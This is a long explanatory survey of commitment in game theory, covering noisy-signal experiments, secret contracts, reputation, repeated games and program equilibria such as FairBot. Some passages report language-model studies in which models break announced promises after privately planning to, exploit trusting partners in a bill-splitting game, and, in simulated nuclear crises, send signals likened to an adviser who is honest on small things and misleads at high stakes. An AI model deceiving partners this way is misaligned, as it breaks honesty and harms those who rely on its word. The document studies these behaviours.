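### What players did

Huck and Müller ran the game with 120 economics students in Berlin, 40 at each of three noise levels. Half were leaders and half were followers. They kept their roles for five rounds, with a new partner each time. In the noisy versions, the leader wrote a choice on a sticker, stuck it inside an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips. The chip determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the false one on the outside. The follower read the outside, wrote down a reply and only then opened the envelope.

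| Leaders playing S, out of 20 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 15 | 17 | 17 | 14 | 14 |
| 1% noise | 13 | 16 | 18 | 17 | 19 |
| 10% noise | 7 | 10 | 9 | 11 | 14 |

With 1% noise, 19 of the 20 leaders committed in the last round, whereas none would in Bagwell's equilibrium. The group with 10% noise began closer to Bagwell's prediction and then moved away from it. To see whether the trend would continue, Huck and Müller ran another session at 10% noise, with 11 leaders and ten rounds. Three leaders played S in the first round, and nine did in each of the last three rounds. The same two leaders held out each time and explained afterwards that C seemed less risky, since S could bring the lowest payoff.

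Leaders committed more often with 1% noise than with none, which no theory predicts. Huck and Müller attribute this mainly to boredom. With perfect observation the game was so simple that some leaders seemed to vary their choices just for a change, and only three of their 23 C choices followed a bad experience with S. Resentment also played a part. Followers answered 8 of the 77 visible S moves with C, which cost them money, much as responders in the Ultimatum Game pay to reject a low offer.

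Followers in the noisy games mostly trusted the signal. They answered an S signal with C less than 8% of the time, and a C signal with C in 88 of 102 cases. This was sensible, because at the end of the ten-round session, when two of the eleven leaders were still playing C, a C signal was twice as likely to be true as false. Leaders learned that followers responded to the signal, which made committing worthwhile.

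The results count heavily against Bagwell's prediction, at least for experienced players in a small game. They are weaker evidence on whether people play the mixed equilibrium. The leaders' choices fit it, but few followers saw a C signal once play had settled (only one did in the last round at 1% noise), so the experiment could show little about how often followers would override one. The abstract of the published version, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), reports four versions of the game instead of three. It again finds no support for Bagwell among experienced players, but it no longer mentions support for the mixed equilibrium. Müller's follow-up, *The quality of the signal matters* (1999), tested whether players might defer to the leader merely because they knew who had moved first, and found that the quality of the signal was responsible.

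A game with two options per player may overstate the leader's advantage. Hildenbrand (2010), in *Cournot or Stackelberg competition?*, a survey of such experiments, notes that play in noisy games of this size almost perfectly matches the outcome predicted for the leader. When a 2006 experiment gave each player 20 options, the results looked much more like those of market experiments without noise, in which leaders mostly produced less than the theory predicts and followers more. When players have more options, then, a leader may not get the full benefit of commitment even if the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly.

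### When looking has a price

A follower might also have to pay for an audit or spend time reading a contract to observe the leader's move accurately. *How the value of information shapes the value of commitment* (Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer, 2014) reviews a 2004 model by the economist Felix Vardy in which the follower sees the leader's move only if the follower pays a fee. In a pure equilibrium the follower already knows what the leader will do, so it never pays. The leader then has no reason to play S, and the advantage disappears however small the fee.

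Occasional lapses can preserve the leader's advantage here too. Suppose looking costs 0.08 in Huck and Müller's game, and a follower who doesn't look plays S. Not looking costs the follower 1.60 whenever the leader has played C, so the follower breaks even on looking if the leader plays C 5% of the time. If the follower looks half the time, the leader expects 4.80 from either move. The leader therefore commits 95% of the time and keeps the whole advantage.

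This solution may not be available when the leader can choose any amount along a continuous scale. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, Morgan and Vardy show that in many standard market games, a small cost of observation leaves payoffs exactly as they would be if nobody could observe the leader. What the follower observes also matters. In *The value of commitment in contests and tournaments when observation is costly* (2007), they found that commitment loses all its value if the follower must pay to see the leader's effort, but keeps it if the follower pays to see how effective that effort was. The follower can work out the planned effort without looking, but presumably cannot predict its effectiveness in the same way, so observing effectiveness gives it new information.

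Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer object to the whole line of work because commitment loses its value only if the follower is so sure of the leader's move that evidence about it is useless. Outside a model, there is nearly always some doubt about the leader's preferences, beliefs or rationality, and even a little doubt gives the follower a reason to look at the evidence. They cite a 1999 paper by Giovanni Maggi, *The Value of Commitment with Imperfect Observability and Private Information*, which models a leader that knows something the follower doesn't, such as its own costs. When the noise is small, the outcome is close to the one under perfect observation, except possibly over a range where different kinds of leader act alike.

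The experiments mostly support this objection. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer report that in Morgan and Vardy's laboratory study, leaders kept their advantage when looking was cheap but lost it when looking was expensive. *The Fragility of Commitment* also finds that commitment regains its value when players in the model can make mistakes.

### Contracts that rivals cannot see

Fershtman and Judd's sales incentives raise the owner's profit only if the rival's manager knows about them. In the market example from the previous section, a rival unaware of the contract would keep producing 20. The manager with the sales incentive would then produce 27.5, the price would fall to 52.50, and the owner would earn about 344, compared with 400 without the incentive. If the contract is secret, the owner therefore does best to pay the manager based on profit.

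Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, asked more generally whether contracts that outsiders cannot observe can serve as commitments. They cannot if everyone knows that some contract would solve the ordinary problems of employing the agent, and that the agent and the principal have the same preferences over income and effort. These conditions typically fail, and a secret contract can then commit the agent as a side effect. For example, if a rival knows that owners in an industry have to reward sales because profits are hard to measure, it can expect aggressive managers without reading their contracts.

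Secret contracts can do more in games where players move in turn, though the effect is fragile. Gerratana and Koçkesen's *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts under Asymmetric Information* summarises results showing that secret contracts which nobody can renegotiate can support any Nash equilibrium outcome of the original game, including outcomes that rest on empty threats. In the threat game, the threatener could secretly agree to pay a third party more than 1 if it backs down. In one resulting equilibrium, the target assumes that such a contract exists and gives in.

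The target has good reason to doubt that the threatener has signed a secret contract. Such a contract doesn't help the threatener if the target gives in, and it hurts the threatener if the target refuses, so any drawback to signing would be reason enough not to sign. A visible contract doesn't have this weakness, because signing it changes the target's mind.

### How strong the evidence must be

How accurate a committer's signal must be depends on how likely the other side already thought the commitment was. In Huck and Müller's game, a follower should act on an S signal only if it thinks S more likely than C after seeing it. By the same reasoning as for the C signal, this requires its initial probability of S to be higher than the error rate ε. Suppose the follower initially sees a 5% chance that the leader has committed. A signal that is right 90% of the time raises this to only 32%, so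 the follower still plays C. A signal that is right 99% of the time raises it to 84%, and the follower plays S. In the extreme case, Bagwell's equilibrium, the follower starts at 0%, so no fallible signal can change its belief.

A leader can avoid this problem by showing evidence that it could not produce without committing. As Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer point out, Bagwell's result requires every signal to be possible after every move. Suppose a committed leader can show proof 90% of the time, and an uncommitted leader never can. A follower who sees the proof plays S, however unlikely it thought commitment was. Even if the follower plays C whenever the proof is missing, committing earns the leader 0.9 × 4.80 + 0.1 × 1.60 = 4.48 on average, against 3.20 for not committing, so the no-commitment equilibrium disappears. The leader would still sometimes not commit, because a follower who was sure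 of the commitment would play S even without proof.

An inspection that always reveals the truth when it works removes that temptation as well. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer analyse a follower who sees the leader's move exactly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing. In their numerical example, committing is the only equilibrium once that probability exceeds three quarters. In Huck and Müller's game the threshold is one half. If an inspection works 60% of the time and the follower otherwise trusts that the leader played S, a leader who plays C gets 0.6 × 3.20 + 0.4 × 6.40 = 4.48, less than the 4.80 from S. The only equilibrium then gives the leader its full advantage, while a signal that is right 99% of the time still allows Bagwell's outcome.

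When only fallible signals are available, the less a commitment reduces the leader's payoff, the less accurate the signal needs to be. In this game, committing lowers the leader's payoff by 1.60 and a favourable reply raises it by 3.20, so the signal must be at least 75% accurate. If committing lowered the payoff by 0.32, a signal that was right 55% of the time would be enough, provided that the follower acted on it. If it lowered the payoff by 2.88, the signal would have to be right 95% of the time.

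The evidence also has to cover everything that affects the later choice. If showing the rival a sales contract gets it to cut output to 15, the owner would earn 506 rather than 450 by secretly telling the manager to maximise profit instead. A rival who suspects this won't cut output, so the owner has to show that no second agreement overrides the first. Programs that can read each other's code come closer to showing everything, though they too may reveal only part of how they decide. A follower may also prefer not to look, since seeing the leader's commitment costs it 2.40 in Huck and Müller's game.

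## Reputation and repeated dealings

Two agents who expect to deal with each other again may trust each other's promises without any contract, delegate or machine. Breaking a promise risks the loss of later cooperation, which works like a penalty. In Leskelä's example, lending an expensive camera to a sibling seems less risky than lending it to a stranger because siblings will keep meeting. This kind of commitment depends on circumstances, so strangers who will never meet again cannot create it at will.

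### How much the future must be worth

Suppose two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. Mutual cooperation pays each of them 2, mutual defection pays 0, and defecting against a cooperator pays 3. Each promises to cooperate until someone defects and to defect forever after that. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, gives the weight of the next round relative to this one, including the chance that there is a next round. A player who keeps the promise gets

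2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

A player who breaks it gets 3 now and 0 in every later round. Keeping it is at least as good if 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which means

δ ≥ (3 − 2)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

At this threshold, future cooperation is worth exactly 1, the same as the penalty needed to make the promise credible in a single round. If the players don't mind waiting, the promise holds as long as each round has at most a two-thirds chance of being the last.

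The punishment is credible in one respect, because a player whose partner always defects can do no better than defect too. But after a betrayal, both players would gain by forgiving and starting again, and a player who expects forgiveness has less reason not to betray. Renegotiation weakens contracts in the same way. With a milder punishment, players gain less by renegotiating, but they must be more patient for it to deter betrayal. If both defect for one round and then resume cooperating, a betrayer gains 1 and then loses 2δ, so δ must be at least 1/2.

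A long future makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove that cooperation can be a subgame perfect equilibrium when the game is likely enough to continue, but they note that permanent defection is also an equilibrium.

Language models differ in how they respond to the prospect of future rounds. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments with a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of ending after each round. At 75%, the discount factor is at most 0.25, too low for cooperation in the game above. Google's Gemini became less forgiving as the chance of ending rose, and at 75% it always defected. OpenAI's model became more forgiving when the chance rose from 10% to 25%, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

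### A known last round

Cooperation can break down if the players know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a betrayal in that round afterwards, so both defect. Nothing they do in the round before can change this, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) uses this argument to prove that nobody ever helps in a game where one player can give up some payoff to benefit another, if the players know which round is the last.

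In practice, cooperation usually lasts longer than this. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, cites experiments in which 10% to 20% of people still cooperate in the final round. Affonso also tested 25 language models on games including ten-round social dilemmas, and told them the number of rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round ten. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time through round nine but never in round ten, so a partner who relied on its record would have wrongly expected it to cooperate in the final round. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all.

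The figure for Claude may understate how much it cooperates with a cooperative partner, because it played against fixed strategies, some of which always defect, and it seldom cooperated after a defection. Affonso could not tell whether Claude valued cooperation for its own sake or did not reason backwards from the end of the game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that smaller models behaved the same whether or not they knew when the game would end, so some models clearly do not reason backwards.

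Players who don't know which round is the last can't reason backward from it. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), language models played 15 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing how many there would be, and cooperation stayed between 89% and 95% to the end.

### Imitating a more committed player

Selten illustrated the unravelling argument with a story about a chain store. A monopolist operates in several markets, and in each one a different competitor decides in turn whether to enter. Fighting a competitor is less profitable than sharing the market. The monopolist has no reason to fight in the last market, so by backward induction it never fights, and every competitor enters. This result is strange because one would expect the monopolist to fight early competitors to deter later ones.

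Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, resolved the paradox by making competitors slightly unsure of the monopolist's payoffs. In a version of their example, a competitor gets 0 by staying out, gains ½ if it enters unopposed and loses ½ if the monopolist fights. An ordinary monopolist gets 2 if the competitor stays out, 0 if it shares the market and −1 if it fights. The competitors believe there is a 10% chance that this monopolist is of another type, which enjoys fighting and always fights.

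A competitor enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is no more than 50%. If the monopolist then fights, competitors' estimate of the probability that it is the fighting type at least doubles. An estimate that starts at 10% reaches at least 80% after three fights, and then nobody else enters. An ordinary monopolist with many markets left would therefore fight, giving up 1 now to gain 2 in each of many later markets. Competitors foresee this and stay out until only three markets remain. At that point an ordinary monopolist would fight only a third of the time, which makes the overall chance of a fight 40%, so the next competitor enters.

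With 20 markets, the first 17 competitors stay out and an ordinary monopolist earns 34 on average, compared with 0 if competitors knew it was ordinary. Kreps and Wilson note that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of facing the fighting type keeps competitors out while more than ten markets remain.

In *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, Milgrom and Roberts (1982) reach a similar result by supposing that the monopolist might be following a simple rule. They define a player's reputation as the beliefs about its unknown characteristics that others use to predict its behaviour. In their model, the threat to fight can keep deterring competitors even when they think it very unlikely that the monopolist follows such a rule, and the monopolist then almost never has to fight.

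The same logic applies to promises. If partners think an agent might be the type that always keeps its word, even an opportunistic agent gains by keeping its promises while enough valuable dealings remain.

### What a reputation guarantees

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, worked out how much a patient player can count on from such doubt. The player faces a new opponent each round, and each opponent sees all the earlier moves. Suppose opponents give some positive probability to the player being a type that always takes the action it would most like to commit to. In any Nash equilibrium, the player's average payoff per round, with later rounds discounted, is then at least

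(1 − δᵀ) × worst payoff + δᵀ × commitment payoff.

Here *T* is the largest number of rounds in which opponents can fail to respond as they would to the committed type. Pei (2021) points out in *Commitment Payoff Theorem* that *T* does not depend on δ. In *Reputation*, Manea (2016) sketches a proof in which an ordinary player imitates the committed type. Opponents then respond as the player wants in all but at most *T* rounds.

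Suppose the leader in Huck and Müller's leader and follower game instead chooses at the same time as each new follower, so the follower cannot see its current move. The leader gets 4.80 if it commits to S and the follower plays S, 1.60 if it commits to S and the follower plays C, and 3.20 in the outcome without commitment. Followers initially believe there is a 1% chance that the leader is the type that always plays S.

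A follower plays C only if it thinks the chance of S is at most 50%. If it then sees S, the estimated probability of the committed type at least doubles. Starting from 1%, it passes 50% on the sixth doubling, so followers can play C in at most six rounds and *T* is 6. With δ = 0.99, the leader is guaranteed

(1 − 0.99⁶) × 1.60 + 0.99⁶ × 4.80 ≈ 4.61.

If the initial probability is only 0.1%, *T* rises to 9 and the guarantee falls slightly, to 4.52. Patience matters much more. With δ = 0.9 and the original 1%, the leader is guaranteed only 3.30, barely more than it would get without a reputation. If δ is below about 0.89, the guarantee is less than 3.20.

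The calculation assumes that each follower cares only about the current round. When both players care about the long run, the guaranteed payoff is generally lower, according to *Reputation in perturbed repeated games*. A patient opponent may reject a reply that would benefit it in the current round because of how it expects the player to behave later.

Levine and Fudenberg also had to modify the result for games in which players move in turn, because opponents may never see what the player would have done. Suppose each new partner must decide whether to cooperate before the player can keep or break a promise. If no partner takes the risk, even a perfectly honest player cannot build a record.

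### Obstinacy on both sides

A reputation for never giving in is valuable in bargaining. If only one bargainer might be the type that never gives in, it does as well as if everyone knew it was that type, according to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Reputation Effects*. But if both might be that type, each has a reason to wait for the other to concede. Kreps and Wilson found this in a version of the chain-store game with uncertainty on both sides, and in 2000 the economists Dilip Abreu and Faruk Gul developed a general theory for bargaining.

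Suppose two sides each demand 60% of a sum that loses 1% of its value every day. Whoever concedes gets 40%. Each side has a small chance of being a type that never concedes, and an ordinary bargainer imitates that type for a while. An ordinary bargainer who waits a day loses 1% of the 40% it could have now, or 0.4% of the sum, but gains 20% of the sum if the other side concedes. Waiting therefore breaks even when the other side has a 2% chance of conceding that day.

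In equilibrium, both ordinary bargainers concede at about that rate. The dispute lasts about 25 days on average, although both would prefer to settle immediately on the same terms. If each side initially has a 1% chance of being the obstinate type, ordinary bargainers may hold out for up to 230 days. Each expects to receive the equivalent of 40% of the original sum, so delay destroys a fifth of its value.

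### Rising stakes

A player with a long record of honesty may still break its word when the stakes suddenly rise. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 18, while breaking a promise in an ordinary round gains 1. A player would therefore keep its word if the stakes were 10 times higher than usual, but not if they were 20 times higher. If the high-stakes round also ends the relationship, as might happen when one rival gains a decisive technology, the player has no future cooperation to lose.

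The economist Joel Sobel modelled this in 1985 with an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. An enemy gives honest advice on minor matters to earn trust, then misleads when the stakes are high enough. If friends and enemies are equally sure to be honest about small things, the person receiving the advice cannot learn which one the adviser is by counting honest answers. Claude's signals in the simulated nuclear crises described earlier followed a similar pattern.

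Partners can learn more from promises that required a sacrifice to keep. They can also divide a large exchange into smaller ones. In the example with δ = 0.9, splitting an exchange worth 90 times the usual stakes into six parts of 15 keeps the gain from each betrayal below 18, as long as ordinary dealings continue afterwards.

### Unrecorded conduct and changing identities

A player that meets a new partner each time has a reputation to protect only if future partners learn what it did. Suppose that, with probability *d*, they hear of a betrayal and never cooperate with the player again. By betraying, the player gains 1 now and loses 2*d*δ/(1 − δ) later, on average. It therefore does better to keep its promises if *d* is above about 6% when δ = 0.9, or above 50% when δ = 0.5.

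Even a good record may not be enough. Tewolde and colleagues had six language models play four games in which individual and group interests conflict, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. In some versions the models stayed together, and in others they changed partners every round and saw the new partner's history. They could also delegate their moves to a mediator or agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates.

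| Arrangement | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Single round, no help | 7% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| New partners, with their recent record | 32% |
| New partners, with their record and their past partners' records | 23% |
| Mediator | 70% |
| Contract | 80% |

The games with repeated play or changing partners had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Their Prisoner's Dilemma paid 1 rather than 0 for mutual defection, which raised the minimum chance of continuing needed for cooperation to 50%. The actual chance was well above that, so in theory reputation should have sustained cooperation.

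The models did slightly worse when they had information about past partners, although the difference is within the margin of error. This information should also have helped, because it lets a player distinguish someone who betrayed a cooperator from someone who punished a betrayer. Repeated play led to much higher payoffs when Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which higher-scoring models gradually replaced the others. The average payoff then reached 99%, about the same as with mediators or contracts.

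If players can change identities and newcomers are trusted immediately, a player who betrays a partner can escape a bad record at no loss by starting again under a new name. Making every newcomer go through one round without cooperation would deter this if δ is at least 1/2, as with the one-round punishment described earlier, but it would also penalize honest newcomers.

If anyone can run a copy of a trusted AI system with new instructions, partners need to know whether the copy they are dealing with will behave like the one that earned the trust. But Leskelä suggests that AI systems with many modules in common may find it easier to trust each other. Trust could also pass along a chain. For example, if A trusts B because of their shared modules, and B trusts C because of their shared history, A and C could use B to verify an agreement.

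A new model may also behave differently from earlier models with a similar name. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% to 57% between Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 3. A partner who expected a new model to behave like its predecessor could therefore be badly wrong.

### When toughness is a choice

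The chain-store monopolist can build a reputation because competitors think it might be a type that always fights. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a monopolist of this type might have bound itself in advance. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996) asked in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* whether a monopolist would choose to do so. In their model, the monopolist has a small chance of having a commitment device, and competitors see a signal of its plan that is almost always accurate. Reputation then collapses completely, with every competitor entering and the monopolist never fighting.

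To see why, suppose a monopolist with the device plans to fight in some markets, and consider the last of these. An ordinary monopolist would give way there, because it has no later competitors to deter. In earlier markets, it would copy the committed monopolist to keep this competitor out. The competitor therefore can't tell from the record which type it faces, so it still thinks a fight is unlikely and enters. The committed monopolist would have done better not to plan a fight in that market, so no plan that includes fighting can be part of an equilibrium.

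The signal of the plan doesn't help either, because an ordinary monopolist announces the same plan as a committed one, and competitors dismiss any other signal as an error, as in Bagwell's equilibrium. Adolph and Wolfstetter rule out commitments to randomize, which can preserve the value of commitment in Bagwell's game, and acknowledge that allowing them might change the result. Their argument also doesn't undermine Kreps and Wilson's model when competitors think that some monopolists enjoy fighting. Likewise, a reputation for keeping promises is more credible if partners believe that some agents are honest by disposition.

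### Promises without enforcement

Experiments with people give some support to that belief. In 2006, the economists Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg studied a game in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then share the gains or keep more for themselves. When the second player could send a message before that decision, both trust and sharing increased, even though the players were anonymous and nothing enforced any promises in the message.

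One possible reason is that people feel guilty about disappointing someone who expects them to share. Christoph Vanberg tested this in 2008 by giving some players a new partner after they had exchanged messages. Players were more likely to keep a promise they had made themselves than one somebody else had made to their new partner. This suggests people care about keeping their own word, not only about meeting expectations.

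Language models often depart from what they have announced. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told nine models that they had publicly announced a move in a one-off game, then asked them to choose. The models chose a different move in 57% of cases on average, ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash. That average overstates how often they betrayed others, because they broke from the announcement 73% of the time when they could gain without harming the group, but 38% of the time when their gain would come at the group's expense. The researchers had also assigned the announcements, so no model had chosen to make a promise.

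In a follow-up, *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models made their own announcements. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, announced a move, saw the others' announcements and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted the others.

How often models broke their word varied greatly by game. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where the lowest effort by any player determines everyone's reward, but broke it 62% of the time in one where somebody has to make a sacrifice for the group. When models broke their word most often, they had usually stated in their private plans that they would.

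Repetition made some announcements more accurate without making the models more cooperative. In one game, five diners split a bill equally. Each is better off ordering the expensive dish, but everyone gets a payoff of 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both at first announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust ratings rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but their payoffs stayed at 2.

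A high rate of broken announcements could also be harmless. When Llama-4-Maverick played with copies of itself, it broke its word 98% of the time, but by announcing the expensive dish and ordering the cheap one, so the group earned almost 3 each. It did much worse among models that used announcements differently. A single Llama at a table with four Claudes tended to order the cheap dish when the Claudes said they would, but the Claudes then ordered the expensive one. Llama earned an average of 0.02 per round while each Claude earned 2.62. The gap lasted for all ten rounds, even though Llama could see after each round that the Claudes had broken their word.

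## Conditional commitments between programs that can read each other

In the dinner game, Llama did badly because it relied on announcements that left the Claudes free to order something else. Suppose instead that each player leaves its decision to a computer program that can read the other program's code before acting. A player can then commit to cooperate only with certain programs, and its rival can read that condition. This lets two self-interested players cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, with no court, penalty or future dealings to hold them to it.

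### The program game

In a program game, two players simultaneously submit programs instead of choosing actions. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs an action, and the players get the original game's payoffs for those actions. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different one. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) credits two papers from the 1980s with the same basic program.

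That program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. (A standard programming trick lets a program refer to its own text.) Suppose both players submit this copy-matching program in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section:

1. Each program compares the two texts and finds that they match.
2. Each program cooperates, so both players get 2.

If player 2 submits anything else:

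1. Player 1's program finds a difference and defects.
2. Player 2 gets 0 if its own program defects and −1 if it cooperates.

Any change therefore lowers player 2's payoff from 2 to at most 0. The same holds for player 1, so the two copies form a program equilibrium. The table shows the payoffs when players choose among three programs, with the row player's payoff first.

| | Copy-matching | Always cooperate | Always defect |
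|---|---|---|---|
| **Copy-matching** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Always cooperate** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Always defect** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Copy-matching does at least as well as always defecting against every program in the table, and it does better against itself. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a player whose rival always defects cannot get more than 0.

In the ordinary game, a player can switch to defecting without changing what the other does, so a bare promise fails. In the program game, a player can defect only by submitting a different program, and the other program reads it and defects too. Neither player has to go first. This assumes that each player runs the program it discloses, which may be hard to prove.

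### How much conditional commitments can achieve

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) ask which outcomes players could reach with conditional commitments of any kind. In their model, each player may pick a commitment device, such as a program, a lawyer or a newspaper advertisement. The device determines the player's action based on the other player's device.

They prove that every two-player game with a finite number of actions has a set of devices whose equilibria yield every pair of payoffs that meets two conditions. The players must be able to reach the payoffs on average by coordinating their actions, with a shared lottery if necessary. Each player must also get at least the lowest payoff that the other could force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that minimum is 0, so the theorem covers mutual cooperation, mutual defection and a wide range of unequal outcomes.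 Economists call such a result a folk theorem, after a similar one for repeated games, but here the players get the same range of outcomes from a single round.

The theorem requires each device to respond to the other player's device, not to the action that device chooses. Without this rule, each commitment can depend on the other's result, and together they can fail to determine an outcome. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. If two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each commit to matching the other's action, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection fit their commitments.

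Kalai and colleagues also require commitment to be voluntary, so a player can always choose an action without committing, and the other player's device cannot respond to the action chosen. In one of their examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, a tough lawyer or no lawyer. A flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, and all the lawyers know each other's type. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse for a spouse than the alternatives, whatever the other spouse does, so in one equilibrium both hire flexible lawyers and cooperate.

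In some games, players need a shared lottery to reach the best equal payoff. In another of their examples, two players can each fight or give way. If both fight, each gets 2. If only one fights, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If neither fights, both get 0. No fixed pair of actions gives both players more than 2, but tossing a coin to decide who fights gives each of them 5 on average. If they randomised separately, they would sometimes both fight or both give way, and the best equal payoff would average about 3.1 each.

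Devices can toss the coin together. For example, each player could attach a 0 or 1 to its device, with player 1 fighting if the numbers match and player 2 fighting if they differ. If either player picks its number at random, the other cannot change the odds. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that Tennenholtz's earlier theorem covers only the payoffs that players can reach by randomising separately.

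The folk theorem shows what is mathematically possible, but Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices may not be natural for real players to use.

### Why exact matching is brittle

The copy-matching program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Critch (2016) points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Writing one in C++ and the other in Python has the same result. If two groups independently had the same idea, their programs would probably defect against each other.

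A player could give its program a list of program texts to cooperate with. But someone would have to judge every program on the list beforehand, and the player's program would still defect against a harmless variant that wasn't listed. A more robust program would respond to what the other program does, regardless of how it is written. It could try to prove what the other program will do, or run it to find out.

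### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though the reason is harder to see. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it seems that both should fail to find a proof and then defect. Critch reports that dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, Critch included, got this wrong at first. The two programs cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.

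Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If there is a proof that the first FairBot cooperates, the second will find it and cooperate. The same is true with the roles reversed.
2. A proof of P includes a proof that each of them cooperates. So if P is provable, both programs cooperate, which makes P true.
3. Step 2 follows from the two programs' code, so the proof system can prove it.
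4. By Löb's theorem, the proof system can therefore prove P.
5. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

The argument relies mainly on Löb's theorem, which has a short proof. Suppose the system can prove that if P is provable, then P is true. Logicians can construct a sentence L that says "if L is provable, then P is true". Now suppose L is provable. The system can then prove both L and that L is provable, and combining the two gives a proof of P. Since P is true if it is provable, P is true. This reasoning shows that if L is provable, then P is true, which is what L says. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it proves L, and P follows.

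Real programs cannot search for proofs forever. Critch proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and shows that two programs cooperate if each one cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its length limit, that the other will. This works even if the programs share no code, as long as each one's limit is high enough and allows for the length of the other's code.

The result depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) compares FairBot, which it calls DupocBot, with its mirror image, a program that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Two copies of the mirror image defect against each other, even though its rule sounds more generous. The argument is the same as the one showing that two FairBots cooperate, with the two actions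 swapped.

FairBot's mirror image is FairBot with the words "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. When the two programs meet, FairBot defects and its mirror image cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues show that the two must choose opposite actions because the swap turns each program into the other. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

FairBot also cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally, which earns it 2 when defecting would have earned it 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues defend this by arguing that many things in the world behave like unconditional cooperators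 but are owed nothing in return. For example, people have no reason to spread a cold virus to their friends just because it "chooses" not to mutate into something worse.

In practice, the difficulty is finding the proofs. Barasz and colleagues warn that the computations might be intractably long, and Cooper and colleagues add that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network. Even ordinary code is hard to analyze. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs of any kind received each other's source code. The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random.

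### Cooperating by simulation

Simulating another program takes less insight than proving something about it. But if two programs each simulate the other, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's action.

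When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one happens to cooperate outright. With ε = 0.05, the chain is 20 program runs long on average. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that simulated it copies its move, and so on back to the start, so both players always cooperate.

To see whether a rival could gain by submitting something else, suppose its program cooperates with probability *q*. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. In this Prisoner's Dilemma a player gains 3 when the other cooperates and gives up 1 by cooperating itself, so the rival gets

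3[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

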